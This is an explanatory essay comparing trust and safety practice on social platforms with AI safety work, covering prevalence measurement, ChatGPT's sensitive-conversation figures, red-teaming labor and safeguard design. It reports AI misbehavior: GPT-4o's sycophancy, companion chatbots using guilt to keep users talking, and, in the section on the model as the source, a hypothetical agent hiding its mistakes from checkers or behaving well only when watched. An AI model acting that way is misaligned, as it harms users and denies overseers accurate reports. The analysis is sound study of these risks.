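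Meta's internal research has since become a legal problem for the company. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury found that its platforms harm children. *Jury finds Meta's platforms are harmful to children* (Lee) reports that the jurors considered, among other things, whether Meta had failed to disclose what it knew about the prevalence of content about teen suicide. In August Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to settle with 52 attorneys general, without admitting wrongdoing (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*). Neither outcome settles which measure is better, but a company's lawyers may conclude that it is safer not to survey users at all.

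### Benchmark scores and real conversations

AI developers usually report how a model scores on benchmarks (fixed sets of test prompts) or how often jailbreaks succeed against it. The rate of harm in real use also depends on how often people make harmful requests. Suppose one model fails on 1% of harmful requests and receives one in every 1,000 conversations, while another fails on 10% but receives one in every 100,000. The first gives a harmful answer in one conversation in 100,000, and the second in one in a million. The second model therefore gives harmful answers a tenth as often in real use, even though its failure rate in testing is ten times higher.

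OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) reports both kinds of figure for ChatGPT. The company tested versions of GPT-5 from August and October on difficult conversations, and estimated how often similar subjects came up among real users.

| Subject | Weekly users showing signs of it | Messages showing signs of it | Acceptable answers in tests, August and October | Estimated drop in unacceptable answers in real use |
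|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 0.07% | 0.01% | 27%, then 92% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% | 0.05% | 77%, then 91% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 0.15% | 0.03% | 50%, then 97% | 80% |

The 0.15% figure for suicide covers users whose conversations included explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users by September 2026, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026). If the rate hasn't changed, 0.15% is about 1.5 million people a week.

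These percentages estimate how many users may be in trouble, not how many ChatGPT has harmed. To estimate the harm, an outsider would also need to know how often the model answers these users badly, but OpenAI published only the change in that rate. A 65% drop could mean that unacceptable answers fell from 10% to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%.

The tests predicted the direction of the change better than its size. In the mental health tests, unacceptable answers fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of 89%, compared with 65% in real use. For suicide, the two drops were close, at 61% and 65%. OpenAI chose hard cases for the tests, so the scores are a poor guide to ordinary conversations. The October model scored 0.706 on threatening harassment in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, but that doesn't mean it would write the forty messages to a former partner three times in ten.

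OpenAI cautions that its estimates may change materially and that its detector produces some false positives. If the detector wrongly flagged one user in 1,000, those errors would make up two-thirds of the 0.15%. OpenAI doesn't say whether it corrected for false positives. The clinicians who judged the model's answers agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. If they considered half of the answers unacceptable, their agreement corrected for chance (kappa) would be about 0.42 to 0.54, roughly the same as for the two reviewers who confirmed only half of each other's flags.

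Single messages may also be the wrong thing to sample, since OpenAI has written that signs of risk can be spread across a conversation.

Still, experienced trust and safety analysts would recognize most of this method, including the warning about false positives. At least one major developer has adopted prevalence as a metric, though it hasn't published the part that would show how often its product fails.

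In its first report on teenagers, in October 2026, OpenAI said they used ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day on average and less than 2% chatted for over three hours straight (Geo News, *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*, 2026). In nearly half of the conversations where a reminder to take a break appeared, the teenager took one or ended the chat within five minutes. Some of those chats would have ended by then anyway, so OpenAI would need to compare them with a group that saw no reminder to show that reminders work. Time spent is also a poor measure of harm, because a teenager can read a bad answer about suicide in less than a minute.

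In November 2026, The New York Times described an internal OpenAI document, leaked by an employee, which estimated that about 15% of ChatGPT conversations seek life advice. Nearly half of those concern relationships and other interpersonal problems, and the company's researchers warned that the advice can inflame emotions, according to *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (Faisal, 2026). Advice that makes a couple's argument worse breaks no rule, so OpenAI would have to ask users how things turned out to learn how often this happens.

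### What outsiders can check

Researchers could sample Grok's images because they were public, but ChatGPT conversations are private, so researchers can't sample them at random to check OpenAI's 0.15% figure. OpenAI's routine transparency figures don't help because they are totals, not rates.

Outsiders can test the product themselves. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the nonprofit Common Sense Media, tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026. After the launch, ChatGPT failed to refer the user to crisis support in more than a quarter of the cases that called for it. The testers also discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account, and no parent received an alert. Parents received alerts only for accounts with weeks of such conversations.

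OpenAI replied that linking accounts and activating alerts can take hours, and that the testers may have finished too early. Common Sense Media answered that some of the accounts had been linked long enough. OpenAI could settle the disagreement from its own records, but the testers can't. The Institute takes money from AI companies, including some whose products it tests, though it gave this product its worst rating.

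Such tests show how ChatGPT treats a scripted teenager, but not how many real teenagers write similar things. Surveys could help estimate that number if researchers can find a representative sample, which isn't easy even for social media. In a survey described in 404 Media's *Meta users feel less safe since it weakened hateful conduct policy*, one in six people said they had been targeted with gender-based or sexual violence on Meta's platforms, but the respondents' average age was 50.

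An auditor with access to the data could check a developer's estimates without publishing anyone's conversations. Meta has done something like this. According to its *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022), outside auditors examined its enforcement figures for late 2021 and found that they fairly followed the criteria the company had specified. Such an audit can catch bad arithmetic or a biased sample, but it wouldn't have satisfied Béjar, because his complaint was about the criteria.

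### Why developers still test before release

A developer learns how common a harm is only after people have been exposed to it. That may be tolerable when a model gives rude answers, but not when it encourages suicide.

Measuring harm among real users also reveals little about harms that haven't happened yet. If reviewers find no case of some harm in 192,000 random conversations, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 64,000 (the 95% upper limit, which is roughly three divided by the sample size). At that rate, a billion conversations would include more than 15,000 cases, and even one might be too many if the harm is help with a biological weapon.

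Tests also have the advantage that the developer can give two models exactly the same prompts, whereas prevalence changes with events in the world. Violent and graphic content rose from 0.15–0.16% of Facebook views at the end of 2025 to 0.20–0.21% in the second quarter of 2026, and Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) attributes this to real-world events. An economic crisis could likewise raise the share of ChatGPT users in despair without any change in the model.

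But developers can test only for problems they have thought of. Until October 2025, OpenAI's standard pre-release safety tests didn't cover emotional reliance, or mental health emergencies other than suicide and self-harm. By then, people had been using the August version of GPT-5 for about two months, and it gave acceptable answers in only 27% of the new mental health tests. OpenAI built some of its new tests of long conversations from real-world scenarios and has since developed others that simulate extended conversations about mental health.

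## Product design, and how a chatbot differs from a platform

A platform's reviewers can remove a million abusive posts and find another million the next day. Ravi Iyer, who worked on this problem at Meta, came to see content moderation as a "dead end." In an interview, Hendrix's *A Design Code for Big Tech* (2023), he compares it to scooping a glass of water from a dirty stream, cleaning it and pouring it back. Cleaning the water is worthwhile if somebody is about to drink it, but he would rather deal with the source of the pollution.

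Many practitioners now prefer to change the product so that less abuse happens in the first place. If a teenager's account is private by default, strangers can't easily contact her, and nobody has to decide later whether their messages were acceptable. A limit on how many people an account can contact slows down mass harassment, whatever the messages contain. Platforms can also change how they rank posts, by giving less weight to what people click on and more to what they say they want to see. The Knight-Georgetown Institute describes a small network, Sparkable, that promotes posts rated highly by people who usually disagree. But it finds that few platforms use survey answers to choose what to recommend.

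Private defaults and contact limits don't require reviewers to agree on what counts as abuse, and they are harder to call censorship. But a private account is also harder for friends to find. Platforms have used some design changes as temporary "break the glass" measures around elections and then reversed them, which suggests that safer designs also have drawbacks for companies, probably lower usage.

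Vykhrest calls the general approach safety by design. While the product is still an idea, a team assesses what could go wrong, then writes safety requirements into the specification. She says fixing a product after launch is "exponentially costlier," but gives no figures.

### Asking people to reconsider

*Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021) describes a six-week randomized experiment that Twitter ran with 219,052 users in early 2021. When someone in the treatment group tried to send a reply that a classifier flagged as offensive, a prompt showed them the text and let them edit it, delete it or send it anyway. The control group saw no prompt. In an earlier check, human labelers had judged 5% of flagged replies not to be toxic. Twitter accepted that error rate, which seems reasonable when a mistake means one extra click for the user.

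Users sent 69% of the flagged replies unchanged, canceled 9% and revised 22%. Of the 100 revisions the researchers examined, 37 were less offensive, 60 were equally offensive and three were worse. In 18 of them, the user only disguised a swear word, for example with asterisks.

Over the six weeks, people in the treatment group sent an average of 5.80 offensive replies, compared with 6.20 in the control group, a drop of 6.4%. They didn't send fewer replies overall. The prompt also seems to have changed some people's habits, since 12.9% fewer people in the treatment group wrote five or more flagged replies. But the more often users saw the prompt, the more likely they were to send a reply unchanged. The study also used the classifier to count offensive replies, so people who evaded it with asterisks may have been counted as improving. All three authors worked for Twitter at the time.

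A 6% drop is worthwhile for so little effort, but it leaves most of the abuse in place. The prompt also needed a classifier and a definition of "offensive," so this kind of design still depends on moderators' work.

### Flattery and return visits

Iyer's larger complaint is about what companies design their products to achieve. In the podcast by Frazier and colleagues, he says the "original sin" of social media was believing that a product becomes more valuable the more people use it, without limit. Teams that believe this keep whatever raises usage, even if it harms users, and nobody has to intend that. For example, a feed designed to maximize time spent can keep children awake, which harms their mental health. Iyer expects chatbots built this way to compliment people more and pretend to be their friends.

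An update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, is a good test of his argument. OpenAI finished releasing it on April 25, 2025. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it agreed with users and flattered them when it shouldn't have. It told one user that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential, but it also fueled users' anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began restoring the previous version three days later.

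OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the model's sycophancy to a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a new training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Users in a small trial liked the new model. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and chose to trust the trial.

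Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that, according to four employees, people in the trial were also more likely to return to this version every day. OpenAI's account leaves this out. The reporters found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT, three of whom died. These cases can't show how many crises the chatbot caused, and some involved other versions. Sam Altman acknowledged that the version OpenAI restored was also too flattering.

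This mostly supports Iyer, except that the harmful target wasn't time spent. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the company cares more about whether users get what they came for than about how long they stay, but that it does track whether they return. When OpenAI introduced advertising, it repeated that it "does not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT," PPC Land reports. A flattering chatbot can do well on return visits even if every visit is short. Advertising gives OpenAI more reason to want those visits, and by August 2026 it was showing ads in countries including Britain, Brazil and Japan, according to its *ChatGPT での広告のテスト* (2026).

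Experiments suggest why people return to chatbots that flatter them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got a sycophantic version rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship than those who got a less flattering one. They also rated the chatbot's answers more highly and were more willing to use it again. The study measured people's intentions just after the chat, not what they later did.

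But people don't always prefer flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study by Meta researchers, examined three datasets in which people chose between answers. In one, people preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%. In another, the figures were almost equal, at 15.8% and 14.3%. The preference for agreeable answers was often strongest where the user was right.

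The largest effect the Meta researchers measured came from personalization. Across 14 models, putting a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points. So even a developer that ignored its usage figures could make its chatbot more sycophantic by adding a memory feature that users want for good reasons.

### Companion chatbots

Companion apps offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, so they have an even stronger reason to keep people talking. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six apps responded when a simulated user said goodbye. Across five of the apps, 37% of replies used guilt, pressure or a similar tactic, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, used none of these tactics.

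In a follow-up experiment, 1,161 people chatted with a bot for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. They sent an average of 0.23 more messages if it replied politely and 3.60 if it said it had one more thing to tell them. They stayed out of curiosity rather than enjoyment, while people who got clingier or more controlling replies kept typing partly out of anger. In a sample of people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, three quarters repeated that they wanted to leave.

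This is strong evidence that more use doesn't always mean more value, although the most effective reply kept people for only about 80 extra seconds. The study also doesn't show that anyone at these companies asked for manipulative goodbyes, which a model could have learned from romantic fiction.

Evidence on long-term harm is weaker. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 again about a year later. People who kept using chatbots intensively spent less time with others in person and had lower well-being. The effects were small, and people already withdrawing from their friends may have turned to chatbots. In a 21-day randomized trial with 183 people, reported in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), daily use of a companion had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships. Three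 weeks may be too short to show an effect, but the trial is a reason to doubt that companions harm most people who try them.

Some users find it hard to resist a design they dislike. Participants in *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) who recognized a chatbot's flattery still felt drawn in by it, so a warning label probably wouldn't be enough. Attachment also makes a product harder to withdraw. When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o in February 2026, users protested that its replacement was cold. Only 0.1% of users still chose the old model each day, which Fortune (2026) estimated could be about 100,000 people.

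OpenAI had known about some of these risks for years. In 2020, its staff debated whether to let the companion app Replika use its technology, after seeing how dependent some users had become. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research there, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the later harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen." Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy by 2022. So the April release is better explained by OpenAI's decision to trust its usage figures over its testers than by ignorance of trust and safety practice.

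### A host and an author

A platform hosts what other people write and can intervene at several points. As *Speed-Running Content Moderation* explains, a platform might leave a post up but decline to rank it highly, recommend it to strangers or let anyone advertise it. Platforms apply stricter standards when they choose what people see. A chatbot writes the words itself, so posting, ranking and recommending happen together in one answer.

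Developers can still use part of this approach. When a chatbot ends an answer by offering to help with something else, the offer works much like a recommendation. A developer could let its model answer a question about fasting but train it never to suggest a stricter diet unprompted.

Most chats are also private, with no bystanders and few signals from other users. But a developer can change the model's behavior at its source, which no platform can do to its users. Twitter's prompt removed only a small share of offensive replies, while OpenAI's October 2025 update to ChatGPT, by the company's own estimate, removed most of the unacceptable answers in sensitive conversations. These results measure different things, but retraining is clearly powerful. It can also spread a mistake to everyone at once, as the GPT-4o update did. Iyer warns that retraining may suppress a dangerous ability without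 removing it, so that someone else can bring it back.

The law also treats hosts and authors differently. Section 230 may not protect a company whose own model wrote the words. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the mother of a 14-year-old who died by suicide sued Character.AI. At an early stage, a federal judge declined to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds. The parties settled in early 2026, so whether the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output remains an open question. Air Canada lost a case before a Canadian tribunal after arguing that its chatbot was a separate legal entity.

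The difference may shrink as lawmakers pay more attention to what platforms themselves design. The Knight-Georgetown Institute counts more than 75 state and federal bills on algorithm design since 2023, and over a dozen have become law.

### When one failure is too many

David Sullivan says in the podcast that trust and safety is "always going to be imperfect." Teams accept that some abuse will get through, measure how much, and try to reduce it. This approach works when each failure does limited damage and the team can learn from it. It is much less suitable for a harm that could kill many people the first time it happens, such as a chatbot helping someone make a biological weapon.

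One way to compare the two is by expected loss, the average cost over many years:

expected loss = attempts × share that get through × chance that one then causes harm × cost of the harm

The figures below are invented. The last column assumes an attack that kills a million people, with each death valued at $10 million.

| | Abusive messages | Help with a biological weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 1,000,000 | 10 |
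| Share that get through | 5% | 5% |
| Chance that one then causes harm | 100% | 1% |
| Cost each time | $100 | $10 trillion |
| Expected loss per year | $5 million | $50 billion |

The safeguards miss the same share of attempts in both cases, but the expected loss from the weapon is 10,000 times higher. To reduce that loss to $5 million, the developer would need safeguards that miss only one attempt in 200,000. Even 95% confidence in that rate would require about 600,000 realistic tests without a failure.

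The developer also couldn't learn much from experience. In this example, the chance of an attack is 0.5% a year, so there is about a 95% chance of no attack in ten years. The developer could go a decade without an attack and wrongly conclude that its safeguards were good enough. Vykhrest recognizes that help with weapons differs in kind from the harms of social media. But one of her main lessons, to prepare for unintended consequences by detecting and responding to them quickly, offers little protection against a first attack.

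This argument's weakness is that its result depends on guesses. If the chance that a missed attempt leads to an attack is one in a million instead of 1%, the expected loss falls to $5 million, the same as for the abusive messages. The main disagreement is therefore over how much a model's help would add to what an attacker could already do.

The answer also affects how many innocent people a developer should be willing to refuse. With the 1% figure, reducing the share of missed attempts from 5% to 4% would be worth $10 billion a year, which could justify turning away many biology students. With the one-in-a-million figure, it would be worth only $1 million, and the refusals might do more harm than good. Even if the estimates are shaky, there is reason to be cautious, because a company can compensate someone for abuse and fix its filter, but nothing can make up for a million deaths.

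Layered checks can help a developer get closer to one miss in 200,000. If the model's refusals, a classifier and an account check each miss 5% of attempts independently, all three will miss about one in 8,000. A fourth such layer would make it one in 160,000. But if 1% of attempts use a trick that defeats every layer, the overall miss rate can't fall below 1%, no matter how many layers the developer adds.

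*Speed-Running Content Moderation* argues that developers should invest most in training, and that a filter on the model's answers should catch only rare failures. If the filter catches failures often, something has gone wrong earlier in development. That makes sense for everyday answers, but when a request is about weapons, developers should want a filter that could stop it even if the training had failed completely.

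### When the model is the source

A model can also misbehave without anyone misusing it. In April 2025, GPT-4o flattered users who mostly hadn't asked for flattery or broken any rule, because its training had rewarded approval too much. A more capable AI agent that learned the wrong goal could do far more damage, for instance by hiding its mistakes from the people who check its work.

Penalties designed for people don't deter a chatbot, because a model has no account to lose. Retraining can change its behavior, but the result depends on which answers the graders recognize as bad. If they notice only obvious flattery, the model may learn a subtler kind. All copies of a model also share its faults, so closing one conversation leaves the same faults in the others.

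Incident review carries over better. In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI admitted it had been wrong to launch despite its testers' doubts, and promised that problems such as deception could block a future release even if user trials looked good. Willison (2025) compared the account to "a good outage postmortem," the report engineers write after a service fails. But the update's flattery was easy to notice, and users complained right away. Reviewers might have no incident to investigate if a model behaved well whenever someone was watching.

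Some design measures should also help, because they work even when nobody knows the intentions of a user or an agent. A contact limit slows down a harasser whether or not the platform knows what he wants. Similarly, a developer who doesn't know that an agent's goal is wrong can still restrict it by letting it open only the files it needs, having a separate system check its actions, and requiring a person's approval before it spends money.

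These safeguards can still fail, because a checking system built from the same model may have the same fault, and people may stop reading the approval requests. Twitter users became more likely to dismiss a prompt each time they saw it, and someone who has approved an agent's last 200 requests may not look closely at the next one.

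## Why AI safety research often treats these problems as new

Nobody seems to have counted how often AI safety papers cite research on trust and safety. The closest evidence concerns the divide between AI safety and AI ethics. AI safety grew out of worries that people would lose control of future systems, while AI ethics mostly studies harm that algorithms already cause, such as treating some groups unfairly.

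### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at 12 AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were between two people from the same field.

That percentage leaves out the 51% of authors whose papers used keywords from both lists. It fits the separate figures for safety (73.5%) and ethics (68.2%) only if those authors are excluded. Random pairing among the rest would put about half of all collaborations within one field, so these specialists do strongly prefer to work with others in their own field, but they make up only about half of the researchers.

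Roytburg and Miller also argue that contact between the fields depends on a few well-connected people. The top 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest co-authorship chains linking the two fields, but the figure was still 53% when the researchers shuffled the field labels at random, probably because any such network has a few prolific authors whom many chains pass through. Only 16.9% of safety-ethics pairs could reach each other within five steps, compared with 21.5% under random labels, which is better evidence that the fields are far apart.

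People can read each other's work without writing papers together. Roytburg and Miller also didn't measure trust and safety, because they sorted papers only into safety, ethics or a mixture. The 12 conferences they studied left out the main ones on human-computer interaction, where researchers often publish work on moderation.

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) compares the topics of 3,555 papers on AI ethics and AI safety. Ethics researchers had long dealt with tangible harms, while safety researchers mostly tried to anticipate risks from what models could do. Both worried about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. Trust and safety is closer to ethics because its staff deal with harm that is already happening. Safety researchers who never read the ethics literature may not read about moderation either, though this is a guess.

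It would be fairly easy to test this directly by checking whether a few hundred AI safety papers on jailbreaks or misuse cite any research on the corresponding platform problem. The count would miss researchers who learned about moderation from a colleague or a previous job. It would also need to be compared with how often trust and safety papers cite AI work, since some already do. Kelley and colleagues, for example, cite both *Custodians of the Internet*, a well-known book on moderation, and AILuminate, a benchmark for AI models.

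### Different worries

AI safety's founding writers include Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who both feared that a machine far more intelligent than people could wipe out humanity. In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned such fears into a research program with five parts: preventing harmful side effects, preventing a system from gaming its reward, supervising work that people can't easily check, letting a system explore safely, and keeping it reliable in unfamiliar situations.

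In all five problems, the people in charge want the machine to behave well and it goes wrong anyway. Trust and safety usually starts instead with a product that works as designed and a person who uses it to hurt somebody. A researcher trained on the five problems would have had little reason to study how eBay caught fraudsters.

This explains the field's early habits better than its recent ones. Since ChatGPT's release, many safety researchers have worked on jailbreaks and misuse, where the adversary is a person with an account, so they can no longer say that trust and safety deals with a different kind of problem.

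Roytburg and Miller describe another objection that engineers often make to AI ethics, which is that calls for justice or inclusion are hard to turn into changes to a model. It applies much less to trust and safety, because staff there work with severity levels, error rates and review queues, which should be familiar to an engineer.

### A preference for technical methods

In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 about research with human subjects, such as interviews, surveys and experiments. Technical researchers collaborated across disciplines less than the other groups. They were also less sure how to do such studies, rating this uncertainty as a barrier at 1.9 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 0.87 for sociotechnical researchers, who study technology together with the people around it.

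The respondents also compared studies of people with methods such as automated benchmarks for each of four risks. For a serious current risk, sociotechnical researchers preferred studies of people by an estimated 0.74 points, and technical researchers by 0.42. For a serious future risk, such as human extinction, the estimates for technical researchers add up to a preference of only about 0.09 points.

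Research on catastrophes that haven't happened can reasonably proceed without victims' accounts, since there are no victims to interview. But many people who have been harassed by someone using a chatbot can describe what happened to them.

Cost matters too. One interviewee said the computing for a typical technical paper costs less than $1,000, while another had planned a $300,000 study with human participants and lost the grant for it. Across the whole survey, researchers rated lack of time (2.6) and lack of funding (2.3) as the biggest barriers. They rated damage to their careers much lower (0.93), but it was a serious concern for some. One theoretical researcher said she avoided studies with human participants because colleagues would think she was there to do "woman" research.

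Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through a conference that brings safety and ethics researchers together, so they probably missed the people least interested in other fields. Their survey also didn't ask about trust and safety. A researcher could run excellent experiments on volunteers without having heard of a strike system, or learn a lot about ban evasion from account records without speaking to anyone.

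### Separate teams inside companies

In the podcast by Frazier and colleagues, David Sullivan complains that safety teams within AI companies don't talk to each other enough. The reason, as he describes it, is that the people who work on catastrophic risk, biased decisions, and trust and safety have different training and report to different managers.

Sullivan suspects that some AI companies watched social media's troubles and thought they could "get things right from the get go" and would need less monitoring and enforcement. He gives no example of a company that reasoned this way, and the large developers do have enforcement teams. Anthropic, for example, banned 11.4 million accounts in six months. Sullivan also complains that people constantly talk about models when they should talk about products, because people use products.

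Separate teams could still explain why AI safety research often treats these problems as new. If operations staff ban accounts and researchers write the papers, a company may know a great deal about scammers who return after being banned but never mention them in its papers.

Even a trust and safety team that talks to everyone may have little say. The professionals Shulruff and Menking interviewed said they had a lot of responsibility but limited autonomy, and that people in their companies misunderstood their work.

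### Rules that outsiders can't read

Much of what moderators know is in confidential documents. Outsiders learned the details of Facebook's early rules partly because a contractor leaked a version of them. According to Blackwell, companies impose strict nondisclosure agreements, so most scholars who write about platforms have to rely on assumptions about how trust and safety professionals work. The Trust & Safety Professional Association estimates that more than 100,000 people work in the field worldwide.

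Companies have a decent reason for some of this secrecy, because a spammer who knows the exact limit on messages will stay just below it. But secrecy also protects companies from embarrassment, and an outsider can't tell why a company has kept a particular document secret.

Some of the knowledge isn't in documents. Shulruff and Menking trace their interviewees' expertise to skills such as curiosity, collaboration and looking at a case from several points of view. Moderators also learn from the cases they review, so a contractor who has spent months on terrorist videos may recognize things that nobody has written down. Contractors take much of this knowledge with them when they leave.

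However, secrecy can't explain why a researcher wouldn't know these problems exist. The international trust and safety standard is free to download, and leaked rulebooks have been in the press for years. Members of Meta's Oversight Board have written advice for AI developers in *What AI Companies Can Learn from Social Media's Tribulations*, published by Tech Policy Press. Outsiders do lack the details, such as which thresholds worked and how many innocent people they caught.

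### The people who did the reviewing

The workers who saw the most abuse had little chance to publish what they learned. Yang and Crosier Samuel summarize a 2019 report by the journalist Casey Newton about moderators at Cognizant, a firm that reviewed posts for Facebook. The moderators earned $28,800 a year, while the average Facebook employee earned $240,000. They got an hour of breaks a day, including lunch, and couldn't bring phones, pens or paper to their desks. They could lose their jobs over a low accuracy score. Some developed post-traumatic stress disorder after watching murders and suicides, and others came to believe the conspiracy theories they were reviewing.

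AI developers need similar work, because somebody has to label examples of abuse before a classifier can learn from them. The newsletter Garbage Day's *Some Complicated Thoughts On AI And Moderation* points out that OpenAI used the same Africa-based contractors as Meta and Google. Its conclusion that AI has given moderators nothing new to deal with goes too far, because Grok made millions of sexualized pictures in days and its maker's own product published them. But the labeling work is much the same, and a labeler who notices that a category makes no sense usually has no way to tell the researchers who will use the labels.

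Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, argue that red-teaming is repeating the history of content moderation. Before social media companies outsourced moderation, they relied on their own employees, who often underestimated the abuse that women and minorities faced. AI developers have also relied on their own staff and are now turning to outside vendors, often overseas. For an early project, Anthropic hired several hundred crowdworkers with no special training and told them to "make the AI behave badly."

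Red-teamers may have to spend an afternoon thinking like a child abuser and writing the requests an abuser would make, a strain that moderators mostly don't face because they judge what other people wrote. Gillespie and colleagues warn that this can cause moral injury, the distress people feel after acting against their own values. They also criticize the organizers of red-teaming events who concluded that nobody had suffered because nobody had used the therapists on call. People may avoid therapists because of stigma, or because they don't realize how much the work has affected them.

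Gillespie and colleagues wrote an essay, not a study, and they acknowledge that there is little research on how red-teaming affects the people who do it. All four worked at Microsoft, which has its own red team, though they say they used no inside information. Their comparison of red-teamers with moderators is plausible, but a security engineer who spends one day a month looking for flaws probably faces much less risk than someone who reads abuse all week.

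Zhang, Suh and colleagues (2025) explain in *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* why having one model attack another may not solve the problem. When platforms automated moderation, they expected the remaining moderators to work faster, often without giving them more support. Software that wrongly flagged harmless posts also gave those moderators more to check. Shulruff and Menking cite a study in which moderators who dealt with child sexual abuse said that tools meant to protect them from the images made their work harder, and that talking to colleagues helped more.

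At least one AI developer, Anthropic, consulted trust and safety professionals when it designed protections for its crowdworkers.

### Layoffs and political attacks

Trust and safety has never had much prestige. Techdirt's *Everyone Hates Trust & Safety. Everyone Needs Trust & Safety* (2025) says people see its staff as "censorial scolds or corporate lackeys" but still expect them to fix human behavior.

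Trust and safety staff also lost influence within their companies. In 2020, Mark Zuckerberg told Donald Trump "I have a staff problem," because Facebook's employees wanted the company to act on one of Trump's posts. Two years later, the company had let many of those employees go, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Realist Perspective on Trust & Safety*.

After Musk bought Twitter, he gave writers internal company documents, which became known as the Twitter Files. Columbia Journalism Review's *Black in Moderation* reports that trust and safety workers then received death and rape threats, and that some had to flee their homes after people published their addresses. Several people interviewed for the article changed their minds about appearing in it. The US government has since restricted work visas for people it considers involved in censorship, according to Tech Policy Press' *Moral Injury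 in the Trust and Safety Profession*.

Some trust and safety workers keep quiet for reasons other than fear. In Platformer's *Trust and safety workers on why they're not speaking out*, some said that publicity wouldn't change their companies' decisions. Others thought they were effective largely because they didn't argue their case in the press.

Twitter's mass layoffs began in November 2022, the same month that OpenAI released ChatGPT. Just as AI developers began to need trust and safety experience, many of the people who had it were losing their jobs or had good reason to avoid attention. But the layoffs also spread their knowledge. Sullivan says that former Twitter staff moved to smaller platforms, universities and vendors, and that some now work on AI. The attacks also can't explain why researchers overlooked the field before 2022, when it was still growing.

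### New platforms relearn old lessons

Like AI developers, some founders of social networks have ignored trust and safety. In November 2022, Mike Masnick of Techdirt published a guide for Musk that set out the usual path of a new social network as the levels of a video game. At the first level, the founders promise free speech. Over the next three, they discover child sexual abuse material, copyright complaints and hate speech, and respond by banning content. Then their filters start removing legitimate posts while missing harmful ones. Later, foreign governments make demands, moderators have to judge posts in languages nobody at the company reads, and by level 13 the company is overwhelmed.

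The order can vary, but Masnick thinks every major platform "ends up in this same place eventually" (the guide, quoted in Gruber 2022). Techdirt later added, in *Elon Discovers When Content Moderation Makes Sense*, that some "free speech" platforms hadn't learned quickly enough to survive.

The guide is advice from an experienced observer rather than a study, and Masnick chose the examples. Still, it weakens any explanation that depends on the culture of AI safety. Founders of social networks don't usually belong to that culture, and they work in the same industry as the people who could have warned them.

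Early trust and safety teams also started from scratch, overlooking some of their field's history long before AI researchers did. In Tech Policy Press' *Considering Trust and Safety's Past, Present, and Future*, the speakers recall that people such as Del Harvey, who led the work at Twitter, saw a problem and had to find a solution alone. But Usenet's administrators had been fighting spammers since the 1990s, and LambdaMOO's users had held votes on how to deal with abuse.

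Money may explain this better than ignorance does. A service with 1,000 users has few abusers, and its founders may run out of money before they encounter one. So waiting for the first crisis can be a sensible risk for the founders, even if it is a bad one for the person who gets hurt. A company that expects 100 million users within months doesn't have that excuse.

New safety teams also tend to start by checking each item when someone posts it, which *Speed-Running Content Moderation* describes as their natural first instinct. A chatbot developer that relies on filtering each prompt is at the same early stage.

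### Where AI companies did use the knowledge

Good evidence suggests that AI safety research has not entirely neglected trust and safety practice. Dave Willner, who wrote Facebook's first systematic content policies, began consulting for OpenAI after leaving Airbnb in 2021 and became its first head of trust and safety, according to IST's *Dave Willner*.

OpenAI also asked more than 50 outside experts to test GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. Gillespie and colleagues report that these experts came mainly from trust and safety and from cybersecurity. They see this as a limitation because they wanted testers with a wider range of social and cultural expertise. This example weakens the claim that OpenAI overlooked trust and safety, since these critics thought it had relied too heavily on the field.

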